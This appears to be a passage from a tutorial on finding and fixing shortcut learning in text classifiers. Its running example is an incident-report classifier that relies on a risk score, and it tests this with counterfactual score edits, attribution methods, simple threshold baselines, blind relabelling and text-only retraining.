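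The 40 reports whose predictions didn't flip with the score are worth reading. In a few, the first prediction may already have gone against the score, so changing the score only made it agree with the prediction. In others, the text may have been unusually strong, or the new score may have fallen between 70 and the threshold the network learned.

A control shows how many predictions flip just because the input was edited. The developer can change the score from 88 to 94, which stays on the same side of the threshold, or swap in another text with the same label. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar control for a classifier that sorted tweets by toxicity. Hiding the word "white" flipped 33.3% of predictions for tweets containing it, and hiding "!" flipped 7.6%. The control, hiding a random word, flipped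 1.8%.

They also tested a classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about a Wikipedia passage, and the results support making both kinds of edit. Rewording "Is X the same as Y?" without changing its meaning flipped 10% of the answers, when it should have flipped none. Changing the question to "Is X different from Y?" flipped only 23%, when it should have flipped all of them. Someone who tried only the first edit would have seen a fairly stable classifier and might have stopped testing.

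### Sweeping the score from 0 to 100

The paired test assumes a threshold of 70, but the network may have learned a different one. To find it, the developer keeps each text fixed, sets the score to each whole number from 0 to 100, and records the score at which the prediction changes. For 500 reports this takes 50,500 predictions, which is a small job for a model the size of BERT.

If every report switches at about the same score, the text has little influence. If the switching points are spread out, their spread measures the text's influence in points of risk score. Suppose the network's output before its conversion into a probability is roughly

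a × (score − c) + t

where t is the text's contribution, a is the weight of one point of score, and c is the threshold for a text that favours neither label. The prediction changes where the output crosses zero, at score = c − t/a. If a is 0.2, a frightening report with t = 1 switches at c − 5 and a harmless one with t = −1 switches at c + 5. Everything that separates the two texts is then worth ten points of risk score.

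Individual reports' switching points are more informative than a curve averaged over all reports, because a gentle slope in the average could mean either that reports switch at different scores or that the network's confidence changes gradually in every report. Trying all 101 values is also safer than a binary search, which assumes the prediction switches only once. A language model reads numbers as pieces of text, so it could conceivably treat "9" like "90", or handle "100" oddly because few training reports had that score.

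### Why deleting the score is a weaker test

Deleting the score line can badly understate a classifier's reliance on the score, though it looks simpler than moving the score. Suppose a classifier uses only the score and answers "not urgent" when it finds none. If 30% of its predictions are "urgent", deleting the line changes only those, because the rest are already "not urgent". The developer would measure 30% reliance by deleting the score and 100% by moving it.

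Deleting the score can also hide the reliance, because a network may use the text when the score is missing even if it always follows the score when the two conflict. Since the score and the label agree in 91% of reports, most predictions would stay the same after the deletion, and the score would seem not to matter. Changing the score so that it conflicts with the text tests which one the network follows.

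Deletion also shares a weakness with attribution methods that hide words, because the network may never have been trained on a report without a score line. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) points out that performance may then drop because the input is unfamiliar, not because the feature is missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) removed random tokens in five different ways and used the models' accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the resulting inputs were. With all five methods, the inputs were much less unfamiliar to models trained on text with similar gaps than to standard models.

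Deletion and replacement gave very different results in a study of reward models, which are models trained to score answers. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several solutions to each maths problem and took the one that the reward model scored highest. With a small reward model choosing among 16 solutions, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5% when the model saw the question and 66.1% when the question was removed. The researchers concluded that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that the question matters little.

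Their replacement tests complicate that conclusion. Using a larger Llama-based reward model to choose among eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%. Removing the question reduced accuracy to 32.2%, so most of the gain remained. Replacing the question with one from a different problem reduced it to 24.0%, which eliminated the gain. A reward model that ignored the question would have made the same choices whatever the question was, so this one evidently uses the question when it is given one. It can presumably do without the question because a written solution repeats much of the problem. Every solution is wrong for the wrong question, so even a perfect reward model could only have guessed, and the drop to 24.0% is not a fault.

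The small reward model showed a similar pattern in its raw scores. Removing the question changed them least, while changing only its numbers changed them a great deal, most of all on simple word problems. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) combines several such tests, scoring each response under its own prompt, a generic instruction, wrong prompts and three paraphrases. Paraphrases would also be useful for the incident reports, because they show how much the output changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

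### Changing the rating in a film review

Ross and colleagues had found individual film reviews in which a new rating was enough to flip the prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 others, all of which contained a rating. They then changed the ratings in three ways:

| Change to the rating | Predictions flipped |
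|---|---|
| Remove it | 9% |
| Invert it, to 10 minus the original | 34% |
| Set it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

Removal alone would have suggested a minor problem, because deleting "8/10" from a favourable review leaves praise that points to the same label. Changing the rating to "2/10" contradicts the praise, and in about a third of the reviews the prediction follows the rating. With only 100 reviews, the intervals are wide: roughly 5 to 16% for removal, 25 to 44% for inversion and 29 to 48% for the extreme rating. The gap between removal and the other two is much too large to be chance, but the gap between inversion (34%) and the extreme rating (38%) could easily be. Inversion also changes ratings by uneven amounts. A 6 becomes a 4, while a 10 becomes a 0, which isn't on the scale.

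In 62 of the 100 reviews, even the most extreme opposite rating didn't flip the prediction. This BERT therefore relies on the rating much less than the invented incident classifier relies on the risk score. Counting flips understates the rating's influence somewhat, because the probability of the original label also fell. Pezeshkpour and colleagues didn't try the other half of the paired test, which would keep the rating and reverse the prose. A language model can now make that edit. In an example from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie" and left the reviewer's rating of 2 alone.

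### How often attribution would have shown the rating

A developer could have found the rating in most of the same 100 reviews by using attribution methods. Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the five tokens with the highest attribution scores in each review. It was in 64% of the reviews with gradients and 78% with integrated gradients, compared with 1.7% for random tokens. The gradient figure might have been higher if they had used each gradient's L2 norm instead of averaging its components.

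The paper's hybrid methods look for influential words in the training data instead of the test review. The best one ranks the training reviews by similarity to the test review, using the network to measure similarity. It then fits a logistic regression on word counts to separate the most similar reviews from the least similar, and takes the words with the largest weights as candidates. A number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words for 99% of the test reviews. Retrieving influential training reviews and only counting their words never put a number in the top five.

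These rates depend on the choice of test reviews, all of which contained a rating. If only one review in ten contained a rating, integrated gradients would show ratings in at most about 8% of an ordinary sample, and a developer reading a few dozen highlighted reviews could overlook them. The choice also makes the comparison with simple word statistics unfair, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge, because those statistics come only from the training data and cannot benefit from it.

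Changing the rating flipped the prediction for about half as many reviews as had a number among their top five tokens under integrated gradients, so highlights are better for choosing what to edit than for predicting what the edit will do. In a small user study, nine graduate students looked for planted cues in misclassified reviews and could test their own inputs on the model. They still missed more than half of the cues, identifying 31.6% with integrated gradients and 47.0% with a hybrid method.

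### Testing cues that nobody has suspected

The developer of the incident classifier already suspected a particular feature. UNMASK, a system by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the search for suspect features as well as the edits. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any input. That code can check the whole dataset for a pattern such as "the two sentences share more than two words".

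GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The system then tested each pattern's association with each label on 70% of the data, correcting for the number of tests, and repeated the test on the other 30%. Of the patterns that passed both times, it kept the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision.

Next came the edits. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a pattern while preserving the relationship between the two sentences. The Python test checked that the pattern had gone, and a second language model, which didn't know the correct label, judged whether the relationship was still the same. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. A pattern counted as used if its removal lowered the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop was statistically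 significant. The table gives six of the ten patterns, with the average change in probability for BERT:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
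| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | Contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The odds ratio is a poor guide to what the networks use. The pattern with the largest effect has an odds ratio of only 3.49, and the pattern with the highest ratio failed the test on both networks. That failure calls for some caution because the pattern is rare and the test had only 27 distinct examples. Its average drop of 7.4 points was larger than the 6.7 points for a pattern that passed with 75 examples. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's power at 0.34, so it would miss a real effect of this size about two times in three. They think it more likely that the networks don't use the pattern, but it would be safer to say that nobody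 has shown that they do.

On the sentiment datasets SST-2 and IMDB, the top ten patterns for each were all lists of opinion words, such as "superb" and "excellent". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and none counted as an exploited cue. Removing them changed the probability by less than one point on average. BERT may still use opinion words, because the edits had to keep the sentiment. A review that lost "terrible" still contained other negative wording. Numeric ratings weren't among the patterns tested, so the result doesn't contradict the rating experiment. It does show that an automated search can miss a shortcut that other researchers had already found in the same dataset.

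### Edits that change more than the cue

Ravuru and Srivastava describe their effect sizes as upper bounds, because several patterns often occur in the same example and GPT-4o removes them together. In one example, a contradiction about temples in Nepal, the edit deleted "all" twice from the first sentence and replaced "neither" and "no one" in the second with "cannot" and "unknown". This removed four patterns, and the whole change in probability counts towards each of them. On a collection of online comments, all ten patterns passed when GPT-4o removed several together. When it removed one and kept the others, the pattern for interjections no longer passed on BERT, although its effect had been 24 points when removed together with others.

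The Nepal example also shows how an edit can remove too little. The Python test's list of negation words doesn't include "cannot", so the test recorded the negation as gone. If BERT reacts to "cannot" as it does to "no", the measured effect is too small. The figures are upper bounds only if the code captures what the network responds to and if the other patterns removed with it push the prediction in the same direction.

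Reber and colleagues deal with unwanted changes by rewriting each text twice. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a positive tone and half a point for clean spelling, so a negative response full of typos scores 0. A language model asked only to make the response positive will probably fix the typos too, raising the score to 2.5. Comparing this version with the original would overstate the effect of tone. The language model therefore rewrites the positive version to be negative again. This second rewrite is also free of typos and scores 0.5, so the difference between the two rewrites is the correct 2 points.

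The correction works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the model's output adds to that of the target attribute. For a classifier, the second assumption is more plausible before the output is converted to a probability, because a probability already near 0 or 1 can't move much further in that direction. Changing the score in the incident reports doesn't require this method, since a program can replace the number and leave every other character as it was.

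A gas leak with a score of 15 may be an unnatural input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that replacing a feature with a random value can produce inputs that never occurred in training, and that one remedy is to draw the value from those that normally accompany the rest of the input. That remedy wouldn't help here, because a score typical of gas leaks would rarely cross the threshold. But conflict cases do occur naturally, and if they are as common in the training data as in the test set, the network was trained on about 900 of them. The developer can also check whether the classifier follows the score on the 180 unedited conflict cases in the test set. If it follows the score on most of the edited reports but not on these, the editing is the likelier cause.

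An edit may also change the correct label. Since the risk score reflects site history, raising it from 15 to 90 might make a borderline report urgent. The 460 flips therefore prove that the classifier uses the score, but not that every new answer is wrong. Similarly, a replacement text received its label alongside its own score, and that label might be wrong with a different score. The developer can ask two colleagues to label a sample of the edited reports without seeing the predictions. For UNMASK, a reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label. If the colleagues gave new labels to even half of the reports with replaced texts, a classifier that changed its answer on only 5% of them would clearly be underusing the text.

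Replacing the text changes many things at once, including the length, the writing style and the details of the site. The incident classifier kept 95% of its predictions despite all these changes, which makes the result more convincing. If most predictions had flipped, the developer would have needed narrower edits to find out whether the classifier was responding to the incident or to how the staff member wrote about it.

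## Why a simple rule can do the same job, and when to use it

The edits showed that the incident classifier depends heavily on the risk score, but not how much of the classifier's accuracy could be achieved with the score alone. To find out, the developer can write the best rule that uses only the score and run it on the same test reports.

### Finding the best threshold

A one-threshold rule has one adjustable number, t, and answers "urgent" when the score is at least t. The developer tries every t from 0 to 101 (at 101, the rule never answers "urgent") and counts how many training reports each one gets right. This takes little work. Raising the threshold from t to t + 1 changes the answer only for reports with a score of exactly t, from "urgent" to "not urgent". The number of correct answers rises by the number of non-urgent reports with that score and falls by the number of urgent ones.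 The best threshold is therefore usually where reports go from mostly non-urgent to mostly urgent, which is 70 for the incident reports.

The developer can also fit a second threshold to the network's predictions instead of the labels, because the two thresholds may differ. If the labels gave 70 and the predictions gave 64, comparing the network with a rule at 70 would make the text look more influential than it is. The developer should also check for simple patterns in the score that one threshold misses, since the network's use of them could be mistaken for reading the text. For example, the older system might give a score of 0 to reports it failed to process, some of them urgent. A rule with two or three cut-offs would handle that.

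### Comparing the rule with the network

On the 2,000 test reports, the comparison gives these counts:

| | Rule right | Rule wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 1,800 | 40 | 1,840 |
| Network wrong | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 1,820 | 180 | 2,000 |

The rule is right on 91% of reports and the network on 92%. They give the same answer on 1,940 reports, or 97%. Because there are only two labels, this includes every report that both get wrong.

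Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both answer "not urgent" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The rule labels 30% of reports "urgent." If the network does too, chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.97 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.93. With only 60 disagreements, the network's share must be between 27% and 33%, and kappa stays at about 0.93 throughout that range.

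Any two decent classifiers agree often, so 0 is the wrong baseline for this kappa. A perfect classifier would agree with the rule on 1,820 reports, for a kappa of 0.79. A network with the same 8% error rate as the incident classifier, but with errors independent of the rule's, would have a kappa of about 0.63. The incident classifier agrees with the rule more than a perfect classifier would because 140 of its 160 errors are ones the rule also makes.

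McNemar's test checks whether the network's small lead in accuracy could be due to chance. It uses only the 60 disagreements, which should split about evenly if the two are equally accurate. The network is right on 40 and the rule on 20, so the statistic is (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7. Equally accurate classifiers would produce a value at least that high only about 1% of the time. The lead is probably real, but it amounts to 20 reports in 2,000, or one percentage point of accuracy, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.8 points.

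The gain looks even less impressive when the conflict cases are counted separately. The network is right on 40 of the 180 conflict cases (22%) and on 1,800 of the other 1,820 reports (99%). Compared with the rule, it gets 40 more reports right where the score is misleading, but 20 fewer where the score alone would have been enough.

The network may not have got even those 40 right by reading the text. If it had only learned an approximate version of the rule's threshold, it would disagree with the rule on reports scoring 68 or 71, and some of those answers would be right by luck. Sorting the 60 disagreements by score shows whether they cluster near the threshold. If the network answers "urgent" for a gas smell with a score of 15, the text must have influenced the answer. The developer should read all 60 before dismissing the extra point of accuracy, because a missed gas leak lowers accuracy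 by the same amount as an unnecessary call-out.

### Models trained on half of the input

The rule is a very small partial-input baseline, a model trained on only one part of the input to show how well that part alone predicts the label. Researchers often used such baselines in natural language inference, the task on which Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa. In this task, the classifier judges how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise), so someone who has only the hypothesis shouldn't be able to do much better than guess.

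Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested this on ten datasets. They took InferSent, a competitive network at the time, and modified it to encode only the hypothesis. It clearly beat the strategy of always giving the most common label on six of the ten. These are some of the test accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best published full model |
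|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| SPR | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| FN+ | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| DPR | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

On SPR, a model given half of the input beat every published model given all of it. SNLI attracted more attention because it was large and popular. Its makers had shown crowdworkers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The workers developed habits that revealed the label, such as adding a negation to produce a contradiction.

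One way to compare such results is to measure each model's improvement over always predicting the most common label, then calculate the partial model's improvement as a share of the full model's. On SNLI, that share is 34.7 of 55 points, or 63%. For the incident reports, the rule achieves 21 of the network's 22 points, or 95%.

Researchers still use the method with newer networks. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for instance, trains its hypothesis-only model on top of ELECTRA, a pretrained transformer.

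### What a strong baseline leaves open

A partial-input baseline is a separate model that measures the dataset, so its success doesn't prove that the full model ignores the rest of the input. The best SNLI model was 20 points more accurate than the hypothesis-only one, so it must have used the premise at least some of the time. Even equal accuracy wouldn't prove that the full model used the same shortcut. If the text and the score each pointed to the right label in the same 91% of reports, a network that used only the text would match the rule exactly, and you would need interventions to tell them apart. A baseline's low accuracy doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because some need both parts of the input. For example, a model trained on hypotheses alone cannot learn to count the words that the premise and hypothesis share.

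A recent dispute in psychology is about the same gap. In 2025, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It takes a written description of an experiment and predicts the participant's choices, often better than cognitive models designed for that task.

Xie and Zhu argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat those models when Xie and Zhu gave it no task, and it did poorly on other tasks when they removed the history of choices.

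Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further with the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They tried three alterations:

- With the instructions removed, Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- With everything removed except the choices themselves, it beat them on two.
- With the instructions replaced by an order always to answer "J", it again beat them on all four.

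Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. But Centaur predicted significantly better with its full input than with any of the altered versions, so it makes some use of what they removed. Liu and Ding acknowledge this and add that the full input may have helped because it resembled the fine-tuning data. The "always J" test is the least convincing of the three. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and a person making the same prediction might also disregard an instruction that the participant's earlier choices contradicted. The results show that Centaur can beat the cognitive models without being told the task, so beating them is poor evidence that it has modelled how people do the task.

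In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Centaur made choices itself instead of predicting a person's. In one task the rewards switched without warning, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. It had trouble behaving like a human even on tasks from its training data. A model that depended on a real participant's earlier choices would fail this way, but there could be other causes.

Medical imaging offers a parallel to the incident case, with a pathologist's judgement in place of the risk score. Some networks predict biomarkers, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene, from microscope images of tumours. According to a University of Warwick press release of March 2026, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, such networks scored just over 80% accuracy on certain tasks, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess by eye, reached around 75%.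 The underlying study, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer and describes the gain over routine features as modest for several biomarkers. The network may be able to work out the grade from the image, but it can't copy it from a separate field, as the incident classifier can with the risk score.

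The Warwick researchers also tested the networks within groups of patients who shared a feature, such as only high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially, because a cue that is the same for every patient in a group can't help to tell them apart. The developer of the incident classifier can likewise test it within groups of reports with similar scores. Always answering "urgent" is right for 85% of the 600 test reports with scores of 70 or more, and always answering "not urgent" is right for 94% of the other 1,400. The network is worth using only if it beats those figures, and it gets only 20 more reports right across both groups.

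### Three reasons why the score predicts the label

What the developer should do next depends on why the rule works. Somebody may have computed the labels from the score, which is common in public datasets. In *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used Kindle book reviews labeled "positive" for 4 or 5 stars and "negative" for 1 or 2, and left out the 3-star reviews. They also used Wikipedia comments labeled "toxic" if human raters gave them an average above 0.7 and "non-toxic" if the average was below 0.5. If the stars or the average stayed in the input, a threshold on that number would be right every time. The IMDB dataset's labels also come from reviewers' star ratings, so when a reviewer repeats the rating in the prose, the classifier receives something very close to the label. A milder version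 of this problem occurs when people assign the labels by hand but can see the score, which influences them.

Alternatively, the score may be valid but incomplete evidence. A site's history, for example, may partly indicate urgency. In that case, the network should still give the score some weight, but rely on the text more than it does now.

The score could also predict the labels because of a leak or an accident in how the data was collected. A leak is information that won't be available when the classifier has to decide. For example, if the older system raises a report's score after a manager marks the report urgent, archived scores would predict the labels very well but scores on new reports would not. An accident of collection could be that most of the urgent reports came from a region where scores run high. In both cases, the rule and the network would do well on the test set but worse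 in use.

### Relabelling with the score hidden

To find out whether the score influenced the labels, the developer can draw 200 reports at random, delete the score line, and have people who haven't worked on these reports label them again under the original instructions. In the running example, 6 of the 200 labels change (3%, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 6%), so the labels reflect the text.

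If the score swayed the original labellers, some reports would have an old label that agrees with the score and a new label that doesn't. At most six reports here fit that pattern. Some of them may reflect ordinary disagreement, which the developer can estimate by having a second group label the same reports with the score visible. In others, the site's history may have rightly decided the label. A random sample of 200 contains only about 18 conflict cases, so it is worth relabelling all 180 in the test set as well. If people who cannot see the score still choose the label that goes against it, they must have relied on the text.

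People who had only the text matched the existing labels on 97% of the reports, while the network, which also had the score, matched them on 92%. The reports therefore contain a good deal of information that the network isn't using.

Blind relabelling doesn't detect a leak, because the labels may follow perfectly from the text even if the scores were altered afterwards. The developer instead has to check when the older system recorded each score and whether it later changed any. Detecting an accident of collection requires testing the rule on reports from other sites or a later period.

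### When the score produced the labels

Had most of the labels changed, the obvious repair would have been to delete the score from the input and retrain. But this doesn't work if the labels came from the score. Suppose "urgent" in the dataset simply means a score of 70 or more. Then, for any text,

P(label is "urgent" given the text) = P(score is 70 or more given the text)

The loss is lowest when the network outputs the probability on the left, so training pushes it towards the one on the right. The retrained network has therefore learned to predict the older system's output. For the broken vending machine at a site with a terrible record, the "correct" answer is still "urgent", and the network gets it by recognising the site. It would be a less accurate copy of a rule that was already perfect.

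A classifier that reproduces the score is useful if the score won't be available later. For example, people train sentiment classifiers on star ratings because most writing about films and books has no stars. If the score will be available and the aim is to judge the reports, retraining on the same labels won't help. The developer needs new labels from people who haven't seen the score.

### Which cues count as spurious

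Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in the dispute over which cues are spurious. In *Competency Problems*, they treat every correlation between a single feature and a label as spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a favourable film review, because the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence.

Their model of how such correlations arise is simple. Imagine a dataset with two equally common labels and a writer who discards an example with probability r whenever "amazing" occurs in a negative one. Among the examples with "amazing" that remain, the share of positive ones is 1 / (2 − r). If r is one half, this is 67%, and collecting more examples from the same writer doesn't bring it back to 50%. To detect the imbalance, they use the statistic

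z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is how often the feature occurs, p̂ is the share of those examples with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature carried no information. For high scores in the incident test set, with the overall 30% as p₀, z is (0.85 − 0.30) / √(0.3 × 0.7 / 600), or about 29. That is an enormous value, but words like "fire" and "injured" would probably fail the test too, and nobody wants an incident classifier to ignore them.

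Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" helps if the goal is to classify reviews accurately, but they object to it when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. An organisation sorting incident reports needs only accurate classification, so under their definition, it has little reason to reject the score.

Eisenstein distinguishes two properties that this definition treats as one: whether a feature predicts the label, and whether changing the feature would change the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't alter the opinion. A word can also affect the label without predicting it. Suppose half of all positive reviews contain "is delicious" and half "isn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split evenly between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". No single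 word predicts the label, yet changing any of these words reverses the opinion. Eisenstein would concentrate on cues like "pizza", which predict the label without affecting it. Identifying them takes knowledge of the subject, and he argues that no statistical definition can replace that knowledge.

Which test suits a cue depends on whether the cue bears on the correct label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests and sensitivity tests. In an invariance test, the edit has no bearing on the label, so the prediction should stay the same. In a sensitivity test, a minimal edit changes the correct label, so the prediction should change too. Changing the risk score is an invariance test only to the extent that the score has no bearing on urgency.

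*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to measure how a feature bears on a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce this label. "Spielberg" is low on both. "Not" is often necessary, because nobody can judge "the differential will not grow" with the "not" blanked out, but it is rarely sufficient. A classifier should ignore "Spielberg" and combine "not" with the words around it.

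Counts alone can't supply these probabilities. Cheng and colleagues derive formulas for them that hold if the feature only ever pushes the label in one direction and nothing outside the remaining text affects both the feature and the label. With P₁ as the probability of the label when the feature is present and P₀ when it is absent, their formula for necessity reduces to

probability of necessity = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁

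The raw counts for the incident reports give a P₁ of 0.85 and a P₀ of 0.064, so the score appears to have a necessity of 0.92. But these counts don't account for what each report describes, and a serious incident may both raise the score and make the report urgent. In the blind relabelling, hiding the score changed only 3% of labels, which suggests a far lower necessity. Hiding the score may understate its role, as deleting it did for the network, so a proper estimate would need people to label reports with reversed scores. Still, it seems clear that the score matters much less to the labellers than to the network.

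The IMDB dataset's labels are based on reviewers' ratings, so "7/10" in a review is close to sufficient for "positive". The rating is therefore hardly spurious by the definition that Joshi and colleagues use. A developer who wants a classifier for prose without ratings still has good reason to remove it.

The type of cue also affects how much a repair reduces accuracy. Joshi and colleagues removed two cues from the internal activations of RoBERTa-large. Removing a planted "!!", which is irrelevant to whether one sentence follows from another, hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the overlap in words between the two sentences, which is often necessary for deciding whether one follows from the other.

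They also found a reason to be careful when interpreting accuracy on conflict cases. When two sentences share most of their words but the second doesn't follow from the first, a classifier that relies on word overlap gets the answer wrong. RoBERTa-large was right on 56% of such pairs in HANS, a purpose-built test set, but on 94% of those in MNLI's own evaluation data. The HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the difference. Likewise, the incident classifier's 22% accuracy on conflict cases may be partly because those reports are hard to judge. If the blind labellers find them easy, the developer can rule that out.

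### When to use the rule

The rule is the right choice when the score defines the label and will be available for every new report, because a network can add nothing. It is also sensible when the score is valid evidence and a network trained on everything, including the text, improves on the rule too little to justify maintaining it. The rule is a bad choice when the score is a leak, even if the rule does well on the test set.

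The rule takes almost no compute, gives its answer immediately and needs no special hardware. Anyone can check why it classified a report as urgent, and two people applying it will always agree. If missed emergencies are worse than false alarms, the organisation can lower the threshold to 60 and use past reports to estimate how many fewer emergencies it would miss and how many more false alarms it would raise. The rule's failures are also easy to describe in advance. A network that behaves almost identically has none of these advantages and may respond strangely to an unusual report.

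In the running example, the organisation could therefore replace the current network with the rule and lose about one correct answer in a hundred. This would be sensible while it works on something better, provided that the 40 conflict cases the network gets right don't include the emergencies that matter most.

But no threshold catches the gas smell report, which has a score of 15, without sending out a crew for nearly every report. The rule also can't classify a report whose score is missing, and if the older system's owners recalibrate it, the threshold of 70 may stop working without anyone noticing. How much the conflict cases matter depends on how common they are in use and how much harm each mistake does. Since people reading only the text reproduced 97% of the labels, a classifier could do much better on these cases.

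## Removing the score and retraining on the text

People who couldn't see the risk score reproduced 97% of the labels, so a network should be able to learn much of the task from the reports alone. Removing the score from the input and retraining is the most direct way to make it do that, and produces a text-only model. This makes sense for the incident reports because their labels don't come from the score.

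### The procedure

1. Delete the "Risk score:" line from every report.
2. Search the free text for restatements of the score, such as "rated 85" or "the system has this as high risk", and delete those too.
3. Apply the same cleaning to the training reports, the test reports and every new report the classifier receives in use.
4. Load the original pretrained language model again and fine-tune it on the cleaned reports with the same labels.

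The developer has to delete the score line because the model can lower its loss by using the number as long as the number is in the text. Restatements of the score have to go too, and they are easy to overlook. The developer knows each report's score, so a program can search each text for that exact number and list the matches for a person to check. "High risk" takes more judgement, because "flagged high risk by the system" restates the score and should go, while "high risk of electrocution" is the staff member's own description and should stay. Deleting the whole phrase is safer than replacing it with a placeholder, because if staff mostly quote the score when it is high, the placeholder itself predicts "urgent".

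The cleaning program has to run as part of the finished classifier, and on the test reports too. If the test reports still contained restatements of the score, the test accuracy would be measured on a task the classifier won't face in use. If new reports arrived with the score line intact, the model would receive a kind of input that wasn't in its training data.

The faulty classifier is a poor starting point for retraining, because it already relies on a number in the first line. It may also have learned to react to numbers in general, so that a phrase like "88 litres" affects its answer. More training might undo this, but the developer would have to check that it had. Starting again from the pretrained model takes only another round of fine-tuning.

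### Reports that are too long for the model

Before retraining, the developer should check that the model receives the whole text. Many classifiers have a fixed input limit, and the software drops whatever exceeds it. *Beyond Token Limits* (Sebők, Kovács and colleagues, 2025) explains that BERT's limit is 512 tokens, two of which are special markers, leaving 510 for the text. BERT would therefore never receive the last 890 tokens of a 1,400-token report, or 64% of the text.

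In the original inputs, the score was in the first line, so truncation couldn't remove it, but it could easily remove a gas smell mentioned in the fifth paragraph. A network that received only the score and some preliminaries could base its prediction on little besides the score. Deleting the score would leave it with just the preliminaries.

Truncation often gives no sign that anything is wrong. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and by default reads at most 512 tokens. They placed each of 177 short texts, from five tasks including judging urgency, at a known position in a longer document of irrelevant sentences. When the decisive text lay beyond the limit, Laya was right 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing (27.0%). Its average confidence was 0.57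 whether or not it had received the decisive text, so a developer couldn't have found the problem by looking for low-confidence predictions. Testing on the original test texts wouldn't have revealed it either, because none was long enough for the software to cut.

The check takes a few lines of code. The developer counts the tokens in each report with the model's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and calculates the share of reports that exceed the model's token limit.

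Raising the input limit to 2,048 tokens would easily make room for the 1,400-token report, and ModernBERT, the network inside Laya, can read up to 8,192. Khan and T found that short texts took no longer to process with a higher limit. But a batch of eight texts that reached the limit took 1,205 milliseconds at 2,048 tokens and 206 at 512.

But a model that receives a long text may still read it badly. Laya was right 60% of the time when the decisive text came first and 38% when 100 tokens of office boilerplate preceded it. Raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved its overall accuracy by only 6.2 points, compared with 21.6 points for a version fine-tuned partly on long documents. That version lost its advantage over one trained on short texts when the surrounding sentences came from other classification tasks instead of boilerplate. A long incident report that also describes two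 minor problems may be closer to that harder case. All the documents were artificial, so these effects may be larger or smaller in real reports.

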